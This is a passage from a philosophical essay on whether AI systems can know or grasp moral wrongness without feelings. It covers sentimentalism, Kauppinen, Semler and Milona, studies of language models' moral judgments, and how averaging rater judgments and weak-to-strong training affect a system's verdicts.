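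A statistician could recover both numbers without a key, using the kind of method that Skorski and Landowska applied to annotators. Suppose that three people react independently to each of many acts. With the numbers above, each person is indignant at 55% of the acts. If there were only one kind of act, all three would be indignant at 0.55³, or 17%, of them. Instead, all three are indignant at 27%, and this extra agreement shows that there are different kinds of act. If the statistician assumes that there are two, she can use the proportions of acts that anger three people, two, one or none to work out that one kind causes indignation 80% of the time and the other 30%.

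The method does not show what the two kinds are. The first kind might be wrong acts, acts that break local customs, or acts that people find disgusting. The data would look the same if the crowd were perverse and innocent acts, rather than wrong ones, caused indignation 80% of the time. The statistician needs the bridge premise again to label the first kind "wrong".

Some researchers avoid the need for an answer key by testing consistency. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes an "acute bootstrapping problem" in using one language model to judge another's moral competence. Its solution is to test whether a model picks out the same moral features of a story after changes that should not matter morally. This can expose a model that judges inconsistently, but not one that is consistently prejudiced. Researchers also need some knowledge of ethics to decide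 which changes should not matter. For example, they must already know that a patient's consent matters morally and a clerk's star sign does not.

People know some ethics; hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. A developer could measure how reliably people's reactions indicate wrongness in clear cases like this and apply the results to unclear ones, much as someone might test a metal detector on coins they had buried themselves. But people may be less reliable about unclear cases, and the method presupposes that someone knew the answers to the clear ones without relying on reactions.

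### Does indignation need an outside check?

Michael Brady and András Szigeti have made a similar point about people's own emotions. Both accept that emotions help us learn about value, but they argue that anyone who uses them for this must also have a way of knowing about value that does not depend on emotion. In *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, Milona sets out their arguments and replies to them.

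Szigeti regards emotions as heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easy one. For instance, people deciding how severely to punish someone tend to go by how outraged they are. These shortcuts fail in unusual cases. Guilt evolved to deal with one person visibly harming another, so people rarely feel guilty about their small contributions to pollution, even though the harm may be just as wrong. Szigeti thinks people recognise this by stepping back from their feelings to reason.

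Brady's argument is about false alarms, the 30% in the example above. He points out that emotions such as fear often start before there is good evidence of danger, because a false alarm is better than a missed danger. He argues that something more discriminating therefore has to check them, and he thinks reason does this.

Milona replies that the same argument would discredit sight. A hiker sees a distant stream, walks closer, and finds that it was sunlight on rocks. She corrected her mistake by looking again, and nobody concludes from such cases that people must know about streams without relying on the senses. Emotions can correct one another in the same way. A man walking on a bike path is angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move, then decides that his anger is misplaced because it is good to look out for other people's safety. On Milona's view, his belief in that principle can itself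 rest on many earlier emotional experiences. People also learn when to distrust their feelings, such as when they are drunk or facing criticism. Emotions also tend to become more accurate as people learn more facts. Someone whose toe has been stepped on usually calms down on learning that the other person stumbled. For this reason, Milona compares emotions to a guard dog rather than an alarm bell.

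Milona's answer about pollution is that emotions can help people know about a value without presenting it. Nobody sees a proton, but people learned about protons by using their senses. Similarly, emotions may teach people what is good and bad for someone, and people may then combine this with the idea that morality requires an unselfish concern for human welfare. Milona admits that perceptualists have not yet explained in detail how the combining works. Until they do, Szigeti can fairly suspect that the knowledge in such cases comes mostly from reason.

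A system without emotions can use part of this reply. Its training data includes people's principles, their second thoughts and their remarks about when anger misleads. It could give less weight to comments written before the facts about the clerk came out, or check an outburst against what the same people say about similar cases. It could reach Szigeti's conclusion about pollution from the reasons people give, even though few of them report feeling guilty.

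The system cannot use the rest of the reply. Milona rejects the description of emotions as shortcuts because, on Döring's view, indignation presents the injustice directly and does not replace the question of whether there is one. A system that has no indignation and relies on other people's does replace that question, because it has to judge whether something is wrong by predicting whether people would be indignant. When it corrects one reaction by means of another, it needs a bridge premise linking reaction to wrongness for both.

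This does not make the system's inference worthless. Milona holds that testimony about value can give knowledge only if emotion can, just as testimony about plain facts depends on someone's senses. If he is right, indignant people can know that an act is wrong, and a system could take from them both the verdict and the premise that such verdicts are usually right. It would depend on people to know what is wrong, much as most people depend on astronomers to know the distance to the sun. If Brady and Szigeti are right instead, people use reasoning to check their feelings, and a system that reasons well might be able to do some of the same checking.

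### "Wrong" and "called wrong"

Someone who thinks table manners are nonsense may still warn a guest that it is wrong to start eating before the host, meaning only that other people will think so. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this the inverted-commas use of a moral word, in which the speaker reports a standard that other people hold without endorsing it. If a chatbot uses "wrong" only in this way, its verdict on the clerk is a correct or incorrect report about people, and the user has to supply the bridge premise.

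Hare thought that someone who sincerely makes a moral judgment in the full sense is committed to acting on it. On this view, it matters whether what a model calls right agrees with what it says it would do. That is one reason to ask about the two separately, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* does. But developers also train chatbots on how to behave. A chatbot that calls the clerk's act wrong and declines to help with a similar prank may have learned both responses from raters, so their agreement is weak evidence that it endorses the standard.

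*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity for each kind of moral concern, then pushed the activity along that direction while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push, so these internal patterns affect what the models say.

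Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether such components are specifically moral. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which kind each belonged to, and 227 pairs passed. In each of 14 models, the researchers found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that strongly affected the model's moral answers. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other standards when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same share when it did not (0.90). So these models use largely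 the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark. They can still tell the standards apart, because when asked to complete a sentence saying what a pair was "a matter of", they favoured the annotators' choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time.

Neither study can show whether a model distinguishes "wrong" from "called wrong", because both test models against what people labelled as moral or as better. A component that responds to wrongness and one that responds to what annotators would call wrong will behave identically wherever the annotators are right. To tell them apart, researchers would need acts that are wrong but that the people in the training data approved of. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters in Liga and colleagues' study and 70 billion in the other.

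Suppose that two centuries ago almost everyone who wrote about reading charity patients' letters aloud thought it was harmless fun. A modern chatbot would probably condemn the practice, but this would prove little, because the chatbot has also learned from modern people who would condemn it. A better test would use a model trained only on text from that period or earlier.

Such models now exist, including Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk either to Talkie or to GPT-5.5 and then guess whether it would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to think that past societies were more moral than the present one, and talking to Talkie reduced this tendency more than talking to GPT-5.5 did. Presumably some of Talkie's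 verdicts were worse than the participants expected. The researchers warn that such a model does not establish what people at the time believed, since it reflects only published text that has survived.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of them continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographer and invented statistics, setting 700,000 foreign Jews against 82,000 in the whole province. This is only one prompt, and it named the topic. The larger model continued a neutral opening with a birth notice. But the hostile columns are a clear case of moral language in inverted commas. The models reproduced what writers of the time would have said, and a bridge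 premise that trusted those writers' reactions would have been false about the people they despised.

A modern chatbot may also be inferring wrongness only from people's reactions, though those of a more decent crowd. There is some reason to think it at least distinguishes being wrong from being called wrong. Reformers in most periods have written that a practice is wrong even though everyone accepts it. A model trained on their writing will learn that this makes sense, whereas "everyone accepts it and nobody accepts it" does not. So it can learn that "wrong" does not mean "unpopular", but it can't learn from this alone which popular practices are wrong.

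### Predicting answers and working them out

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not be competent at mathematics. It would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They think Delphi similarly models common moral intuitions well but lacks the competence that moral reasoning requires. On this view, a model's high accuracy at predicting moral ratings is little evidence that it can judge for itself.

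The comparison is good, but it does not entirely support Kilov and colleagues. Suppose a system has to predict what people will say when asked to multiply 17 by 24. Most people with a pencil will say 408, and many of the others will be slightly out because they forgot to carry a digit. To predict people's answers perfectly for problems it has never seen, the system would have to do the multiplication and know the mistakes people typically make. Similarly, a system that predicts people's reactions to new acts must respond to the features that people respond to, and these will include many of the features that make acts wrong.

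Predicting people's answers doesn't show which answers are right. With multiplication this hardly matters, because different people make different mistakes and the right answer is usually the most common one. Anyone can also check the answer by counting. But moral mistakes are often shared by a whole society, and there is no universally accepted way to check moral answers.

To test reasoning instead of verdicts, Kilov and colleagues asked models to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 published scenarios, and 590 other people chose the better of two responses for each task. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any task. GPT-4o led at identifying relevant features, where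 its response would be chosen over a human's about 58% of the time. These results may understate the models' ability, because the researchers had picked the best human response to each scenario. In a second experiment, they hid the relevant features of new scenarios among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding them.

The researchers estimated moral skill from these choices with the same formula that developers use to train a reward model. Their scores therefore measure which responses people preferred. Treating them as measures of competence assumes that people can recognise good moral reasoning when they read it. This bridge premise is more plausible than the one about indignation, because the judges could see the reasons. But Landes and colleagues' studies of moral advice suggest that readers may not examine reasons very closely.

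The models in these experiments are also old. Seth Lazar, one of the co-authors, writes in the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that he now thinks the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He suggests that doubters ask a capable model about a moral problem, and this test also relies on a human reader to judge the answer.

Haas and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May,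 a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

Haas and colleagues propose testing models with questions they cannot have seen before, including one about artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. They also want researchers to vary both details that matter and details that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answers should change in the first case and not in the second. The format of the question shouldn't matter either. But the paper cites a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

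One might reply that people begin as facsimiles too. A small child calls things wrong because her parents do, long before she can say why, and she learns her multiplication tables by repeating them. Nobody thinks that as an adult she is merely predicting her parents. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system can't be competent because it was trained to match people, but it doesn't answer Haas and colleagues. Their tests concern what a model responds to now, however it learned to, and some adults would probably do badly on them too.

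A further test is whether a system could use what people taught it to criticise them, as the child later does when she notices that her father tells her lying is wrong and then lies to a neighbour. It could do this if it found that people's reasons for condemning the clerk also apply to some practice that the same people accept. Its objection would rest on the premise that people's reasons are sometimes a better guide than their reactions. That is still a bridge premise, but a different one from the premise that what people are indignant about is usually wrong, which doesn't apply here because nobody is indignant about the practice.

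## Can moral value be known without being felt?

Suppose a chatbot's belief that the clerk did wrong is true and well supported, so the chatbot knows it. Kauppinen (2024) argues in *How Emotions Grasp Value* that someone who feels nothing about a wrong may know that it is wrong without grasping its wrongness, that is, without fully appreciating it.

His main example comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, an embittered ex-convict, steals a bishop's silver, and the bishop saves him by telling the police that it was a gift. Soon after, Jean takes an orphan boy's only coin, just because he can. He knows that this is wrong and that he has no excuse, but he ignores it. Then he starts to think about the boy in light of the bishop's kindness, and he lies awake all night weeping with guilt and shame. Hugo writes that he now sees what he did "with a clearness which he had never hitherto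 witnessed". Jean already knew that the theft was wrong, so the change in him can't be that he found this out.

### Mary and the tomato

Kauppinen compares this change to one in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has read everything there is to know about colour. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red, much as the ward sister's listener knows that some clerk did wrong. She can draw inferences about red things and defers to people who can see which things are red. According to Kauppinen, this gives her at best a partial grasp of redness. She grasps it fully only when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

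He draws two conditions from the case. A person grasps a property through experience only if what her experience is like reveals what it is to have that property. If people can grasp a property through experience, nobody grasps it fully in any other way. An alien with no colour experiences that could detect how surfaces reflect light might sort tomatoes perfectly, but it still wouldn't grasp redness as Mary does after her release.

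Kauppinen assumes the second condition without arguing for it at length. It is plausible for redness but less so for shapes. Nobody can tell by looking whether a figure has a thousand sides or 999, and Kauppinen thinks we therefore grasp the thousand-sided figure less well than a square. But a mathematician who can prove whatever she likes about the figure doesn't seem to lack anything that matters to geometry. A system without feelings misses something essential about wrongness if wrongness resembles redness, but it may miss very little if wrongness resembles the thousand-sided figure.

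### Why value might have to be felt

Kauppinen thinks value resembles redness because of his theory of emotions. He holds that an emotional experience prompts a person to act in a certain way for a certain end. Fear prompts people to escape in order to protect themselves, and guilt prompts them to make amends in order to repair a relationship. The experience also prompts the person to treat something about the emotion's object as a presumptively decisive reason to act that way, one that settles the matter unless weighty considerations count against it. Indignation at the clerk would prompt a hearer to protest and to treat the letters' privacy as a presumptively decisive reason to do so.

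A person can have the experience without being motivated. Someone who reads about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti may be angry at the enslavers and yet have no urge to do anything, because there is nothing left to do. People can also refuse to go along with a feeling, as the Stoics thought a wise person does after going pale at a sudden crash. With this theory in place, the argument runs as follows:

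1. People fully grasp a value only through an experience in which what it is to have that value is manifest.
2. To have a value is to be good or bad in some way, and to give people reasons to respond in some way.
3. So value can be manifest only in an experience that is itself positive or negative and that prompts people to respond in that way.
4. The only experiences like this are emotions and simpler feelings such as attraction and aversion.
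5. So nobody fully grasps a value without feeling.

For Kauppinen, an emotion is fitting when the object's features actually give the person a presumptively decisive reason to do what the emotion prompts. So emotions can be right or wrong about value, but they are not perceptions of it. Kauppinen once defended a view close to the perceptual theory but has since given it up. He accepts Brady's point that people ask for reasons for an emotion but not for a perception. He adds that someone can describe what it is like to see a dog just by describing the dog, whereas describing fear requires mentioning the frightened person's own reactions as well as the danger.

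He therefore gives emotion a more modest role than Döring or Tappolet does. He thinks it contributes to understanding value but doubts that it justifies beliefs about value. If he is right, the case for second-hand perception fails at its first step, because people who are indignant at the clerk are not perceiving the wrongness. But his view also allows for knowledge without feeling. People's belief that the clerk did wrong need not be justified by their indignation, so a system's lack of indignation does not by itself prevent it from knowing.

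The fourth step is the most open to challenge. Perhaps Jean understood his theft better once he stopped avoiding the subject, and only then felt guilty. Kauppinen replies that he can't think of an emotionally neutral state in which wrongness would be manifest, and he asks what such a state would be like. His question puts the burden of proof on his opponents but doesn't quite answer their objection. Hugo's story doesn't settle the matter either, because Jean begins to feel guilty at the same time as he begins to think in a new way about the boy and the bishop.

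A similar dispute exists about what it takes to grasp any fact. The philosopher David Bourget notes that someone may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but grasp this only when they picture a basketball beside a small apple seed. Bourget thinks the conscious picture is part of grasping the fact. Others could say it only makes inferences easier, and Kauppinen takes no side. Guilt might likewise have made it easier for Jean to think about what he owed the boy.

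Kauppinen's second argument is that people fail to grasp value where their feelings fall short. In a 2005 study by Kogut and Ritov, people were willing to give more to treat one named and described child than to treat a group of eight. Feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers, and people also find it hard to appreciate how much worse many deaths are than one. This fits his view well, but it also shows how often people know about value without grasping it. People who believe that a thousand deaths are far worse than ten almost never reach that belief by feeling a hundred times as sad. They reach it by counting, which a system without feelings can also do.

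### Colours known by hearsay

Some people learn about colour without seeing it. The philosopher Rodogno describes a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. Rodogno thinks she would still miss the connections between colours and states such as calmness or tiredness, because those connections depend on how colours look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of the meaning of "morally wrong".

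Research suggests that people born blind can learn about colour from language. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. The researchers concluded that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of colour from language alone. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can make causal inferences about colours.

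Blind people's knowledge of colour includes some of the connections that Rodogno had in mind. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that people born blind often have consistent associations with colours, which they pick up through language. Their knowledge also extends beyond colour. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults gave almost indistinguishable answers when asked how similar in meaning words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are.

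Blind people's second-hand knowledge also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. In another study, both blind and sighted people said that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Perhaps few people mention how bears compare with cows, and a blind person has little other chance to find out.

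Blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about objects whose colour has none. A plausible explanation is that blind people can reason from a colour's purpose. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can work out that its colour should be easy to notice and always the same, but she can't work out the usual colour of a mug this way.

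Moral verdicts may divide in the same way. People who condemn the clerk can say why, and a learner who understands their reasons can apply them to the porter. When people condemn something but can't give a reason, the learner has to be told about each case. So a system that has only language should do well on wrongs that people can explain, but depend much more on its training data for taboos that they can't.

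People born blind have never seen red, but they have touched, heard and felt many things, and they know from their own lives what it is to be calm or alarmed. This limits the comparison with AI. The experiments show that language can teach people with many other experiences much of what sight would have taught them, but they don't show what it can teach something with no experiences at all.

### Semler's robot

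In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines philosophers and engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness, so it can't feel anything. Semler argues that the robot could still act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. On her view, these abilities would be enough for it to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

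Semler thinks Rodogno requires too much for having a concept. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and why, even if it doesn't calm her. Most participants in the debate about Mary assume that she has the concept of red before she leaves the room. People also think about pain they aren't feeling whenever someone else is hurt. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

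Semler and Kauppinen disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Semler accepts that nobody fully possesses the concept of pain without having felt pain, but adds that nobody fully possesses any concept. Kauppinen says that Mary partly grasps the concept of red before her release. Both could therefore say that a system without feelings has an incomplete grasp of moral concepts. They differ over how much the missing part matters, which Semler judges by what responsibility requires and Kauppinen by what full appreciation and full virtue require.

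Semler imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. It has harmed someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why and offers compensation. She sees no reason not to hold it responsible. Kauppinen imagines Jean trying to return the coin because he wants to be a better person, but feeling no more than he would when doing his taxes. He thinks this Jean would not grasp what he had done. Both judgments could be correct.

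The strongest objection to Semler comes from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that people regularly understand wrongs that are unlike anything they have felt. They know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine being an octopus. And a person with depression may object if someone claims to understand depression because they have sometimes been sad.

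The reply shows that having had a similar experience is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a particular wrong. It doesn't show that someone could understand wrongs without ever having had any experience, since everyone who worries about octopuses has been in pain at some time. Semler acknowledges this and describes her claim as partly speculative because no existing being clearly has moral understanding without consciousness. But she does establish that Véliz needs to explain how a little experience of pain makes it possible to understand so many wrongs that don't resemble it.

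### Judging without being moved

Some philosophers would say that Semler's robot makes moral judgments only if they move it to act. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) takes its title from three claims that each seem plausible but together seem inconsistent, which Smith restates in *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023). First, moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts. Second, someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, other things being equal. Third, motivation requires a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. If moral judgments are only beliefs, and beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, it is puzzling that moral judgments so reliably come with motivation.

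The second claim has an awkward consequence for amoralists, people who seem to judge sincerely that an act is wrong but don't care at all. Smith allows that depression can stop people from acting on genuine moral judgments. But according to Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, he says that amoralists at best "try to make moral judgements but fail". Saying this about someone who calls all the usual acts wrong is like saying that Rodogno's blind woman lacks the concept of red, however reliable her device is.

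Bromwich argues that people can apply a word correctly without understanding it. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a man, whom she names Albert, who can identify sofas as well as anybody. But Albert believes that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if someone sat on them. Similarly, a chatbot's correct moral verdicts do not prove that it understands what wrongness is. But Albert would reveal his misunderstanding if someone asked him what sofas are for, whereas a chatbot can usually give sensible reasons for its verdicts, so the example does little to show that the chatbot misunderstands.

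Smith's condition also concerns motivation, and a being might be motivated without feeling anything. On a popular philosophical account, which Semler uses, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it feels like anything. On that account, a system that reliably avoided acts because it classed them as wrong could meet the condition. Smith's view therefore counts against a system whose moral judgments don't motivate it, but not necessarily against one that lacks feelings.

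### People who feel no guilt

Kauppinen's view makes a prediction about psychopaths, who he supposes for the sake of argument are incapable of guilt. They may know that they have wronged someone, and avoid wrongdoing when it suits them. But they will not fully understand what it is for an act to be wrong. They will therefore struggle to see why hurting people is ruled out no matter what one wants, and this will cause trouble in new situations. Kauppinen finds the prediction plausible but cites no studies to support it.

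Psychopaths are a poor test of whether moral value can be known without being felt. According to Semler, the philosopher Aaltola argues that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but poor at sharing those feelings, while autistic people are the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler points out that psychopaths might fully understand morality and choose to ignore it. They also have many other deficits in governing their own behaviour, which could explain their failures. If a psychopath misjudged an unfamiliar case, nobody could tell whether a lack of guilt was the cause.

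Correct answers would be hard to interpret too. A prisoner who hopes for release has good reason to give the answers an interviewer wants to hear, and he has heard all his life which acts people condemn. A useful test would need cases that no one has told him about, and a comparison group with the same difficulties in planning and self-control but an ordinary capacity for guilt. Even a perfect score would count only against the prediction about novel situations, because Kauppinen never denies that people without guilt can have moral knowledge.

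Researchers can run a rough version of the test on language models by comparing models that differ in ability but presumably feel equally little. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar reports that when his group added distractions to moral cases, capable models found much the same morally relevant features as before, while a very small model failed completely. If lack of feeling caused that failure, the capable models should have failed too. But the cases posed familiar moral problems in distracting settings, so the comparison does not test how models handle new moral problems.

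In another experiment, the group wrote seven versions of each of a hundred statements, making them steadily better or worse in one respect. They then had models choose between these versions and unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should choose a version more often the better it is. The models did this more consistently for statements close to what their developers had trained them on than for remote ones. This resembles the trouble that Kauppinen predicts, but a simpler explanation is that models of all kinds tend to do worse on material unlike their training data.

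### Would a competent judge without feelings refute sentimentalism?

Lazar also asks whether an AI system that judged well but felt nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. The answer depends on the sentimentalist claim in question.

| Sentimentalist claim | Would such a system refute it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably tell right from wrong without feeling | Yes |
| All moral knowledge begins with somebody's feelings | No, if the system learned from people who feel |
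| A moral judgment consists partly of a feeling | No, but the system would be making no moral judgments |
| Wrongness consists in how people react | No, since the system might just be good at predicting reactions |
| Nobody fully grasps a value without feeling | No, since good judgment may not need full grasp |

Only the first claim is at risk, and a sentimentalist could defend even that one by saying that the system's reliability comes from people with feelings, as the reliability of Rodogno's blind woman comes from the people who built her device. To threaten the second claim, a system would have to become a good judge of right and wrong without learning from people's reactions or from writing shaped by them, which rules out any system trained on human text.

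Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, asking whether it would support sentimentalism if a model's moral judgments turned out to depend on circuits that function like emotions. He cites a 2026 paper by Sofroniew and colleagues, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, as relevant. However, a model can acquire emotion concepts from human writing without having emotions, and it could learn to connect those concepts with wrongdoing in the same way, since people write about wrongdoing in emotional language.

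Disabling those circuits would give better evidence. If the model then misjudged cases like the clerk's but stayed as good at grammar, arithmetic and predicting what people do, its moral verdicts would depend on something that works like emotion. That would support sentimentalists who define emotions by their function, but not Kauppinen, who thinks a theory fails if it implies that a being with no experiences could have full-blown emotions.

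### GPT-5 and the dead dog

Some harmless acts disgust almost everyone, such as eating one's own dog after it has died. Many people call such acts wrong but can't say why, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint, tested GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 on cases like these. The models condemned the acts somewhat less than people do and were less inclined to prevent them. As with people, the models' ratings of an act's wrongness tracked their ratings of how much it bothers someone more closely than their ratings of how harmful it is.

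The researchers conclude that language alone can give a system the structure of intuitive moral judgment. Their result supports this, and it is stronger than the pattern in blind people's knowledge of colour would suggest, since these taboos give a learner few reasons to work from. But it isn't evidence that the models were bothered, because people who write about eating a dog probably express disgust and condemnation together and rarely mention harm.

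In a second study, the researchers gave GPT-5 the chance to act. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the person asking was openly malicious. The researchers consider the gap between its judgments and its actions a serious problem for making AI systems behave morally.

The result seems to fit Kauppinen's account. He holds that grasping a wrong makes it hard to ignore in deliberation. A commander may know that it is wrong to cut off water and electricity to a million enemy civilians but talk himself into it because he doesn't feel how wrong it is. GPT-5 might similarly know that an act is wrong without that knowledge affecting what it does. Smith's condition might even imply that GPT-5 was not really judging the acts wrong.

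GPT-5's responses could have a more ordinary explanation. A person can think it is wrong to eat a pet and also think it isn't her business to stop a neighbour who asks for a recipe. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to be helpful, and when no one will be hurt, helping may be the better choice. The condemnation may have been out of place, because the disgust behind the taboo may not be fitting if these acts really are harmless. The clerk's case would be a better test, because the patient had a claim to privacy that the dead dog doesn't have.

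We can learn as much from GPT-5's refusals as from its help. If GPT-5 feels nothing, something other than feeling made its verdict on the malicious request firmly guide its behaviour, and the same training could presumably do this for other wrongs. Moral verdicts could then have the influence on deliberation that Kauppinen attributes to grasp, even without grasp. This would still leave his claim that full virtue includes feeling the badness of what is bad, and refusing every malicious request would not show that GPT-5 has that feeling.

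## How does a system come to disagree with the people it learned from?

GPT-5 learned from people that eating a dead pet is wrong, yet it condemned the act somewhat less than people do. This verdict is a departure, meaning that it differs from the reactions the system was trained on or from those people would report now. A system can depart from one person's reaction while matching the crowd's, or depart from both.

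A system's verdicts can differ from those of the people it learned from for at least five reasons. Training may average many people's reactions. The system may learn a pattern that corrects some of its labels. Written principles and other later training may override reactions it learned earlier. Users may reward it for agreeing with them. It may also make mistakes that nobody taught it. Only some of these causes give reason to think the system's verdicts are better than people's.

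### Averaging

Suppose that what the clerk did deserves an 8 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 10. Each person's rating then combines three things:

rating = true value + shared bias + individual noise

Shared bias is error that everyone makes in the same direction, perhaps because everyone cares too little about the privacy of the dying. Noise varies from person to person. One rater is tired, and another has just caught her brother reading her diary. If b is the shared bias, σ is the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation), and the noise is independent, the average of n people's ratings has an expected squared error of

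b² + σ²/n

Suppose b is −2 and σ is 3. For one person this gives 4 + 9 = 13, a typical error of √13 ≈ 3.6 points. For the average of 100 people it gives 4 + 0.09 = 4.09, a typical error of 2.0 points. Averaging has removed almost all of the noise and none of the bias, so another million raters would make no useful difference. A system that learned to predict this average would give the clerk about 6.

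That system would often disagree with individuals, because the typical person's score is about 3 points from the average. If a man gives the clerk a 1, his score is 7 points too low and the system's is only 2 points too low, so he would do well to listen to it. But the system would almost never disagree with the crowd as a whole, and it would still be 2 points too lenient.

People who read one another's comments share some of their noise too. If the noise in any two ratings has a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of the average becomes

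b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

With ρ at 0.3, the average of 100 ratings has a squared error of 4 + 2.7 + 0.06 = 6.76, or a typical error of 2.6 points. Adding raters does not reduce the 2.7, so a mood that spreads through a comment thread acts like an additional bias.

A developer can do more by changing who the raters are than by hiring more of the same kind. If hospital staff rate the clerk 2 points too low out of loyalty, and bereaved relatives rate the clerk 2 points too high, equal numbers of each will average to the right answer. Delphi's crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and hiring more of them would not have removed any bias such people share.

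Training on text doesn't give everyone equal influence. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent wording patterns in their data. Someone who defends the clerk in fifty posts therefore has more influence than fifty people who disapprove but post nothing.

A system can also improve on a person by copying that person alone. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported on 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a simple formula, a weighted sum of the scores, to each clinician's judgments. In most cases the formula agreed with the patients' diagnoses more often than the clinician did. Unlike the clinician, it always gave the same scores the same verdict. A system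 that copied one conscientious nurse's ratings of hospital pranks might rate them better than she does for the same reason. It would still reproduce her prejudices, and it would miss anything she notices that isn't in the written description.

Goldberg could tell who was more accurate because he had the diagnoses. Nobody has such a record for the clerk, so the 8 in the example is an assumption, and the next section examines it.

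### Generalising beyond flawed labels

Suppose raters carelessly mislabel 100 of 1,000 stories about privacy, at random. No simple pattern fits those 100 mistakes. If the system comes to apply a rule such as "exposing someone's secrets without their agreement is wrong", it will disagree with 100 of its labels and be right in each of those cases.

Now suppose that the raters get 100 labels wrong because they excuse any exposure that is funny. These mistakes follow a simple pattern, which the system can learn as easily as the rule about agreement. It will then excuse the porter who used a patient's snoring as a ringtone. A system can therefore learn to disagree with careless labels more easily than with prejudiced ones, though a large model may memorise even random mistakes if training goes on long enough.

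In a related arrangement called weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used it to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They had a small model, at about the level of GPT-2, label the training examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor. On language tasks, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to keep its confident answers even where they differed from the labels. It gained much less at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task in the study closest to moral judgment.

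Moses Charikar and colleagues later worked out conditions under which the pupil is bound to gain. They measured error and disagreement as squared distances and showed that

pupil's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between pupil and teacher

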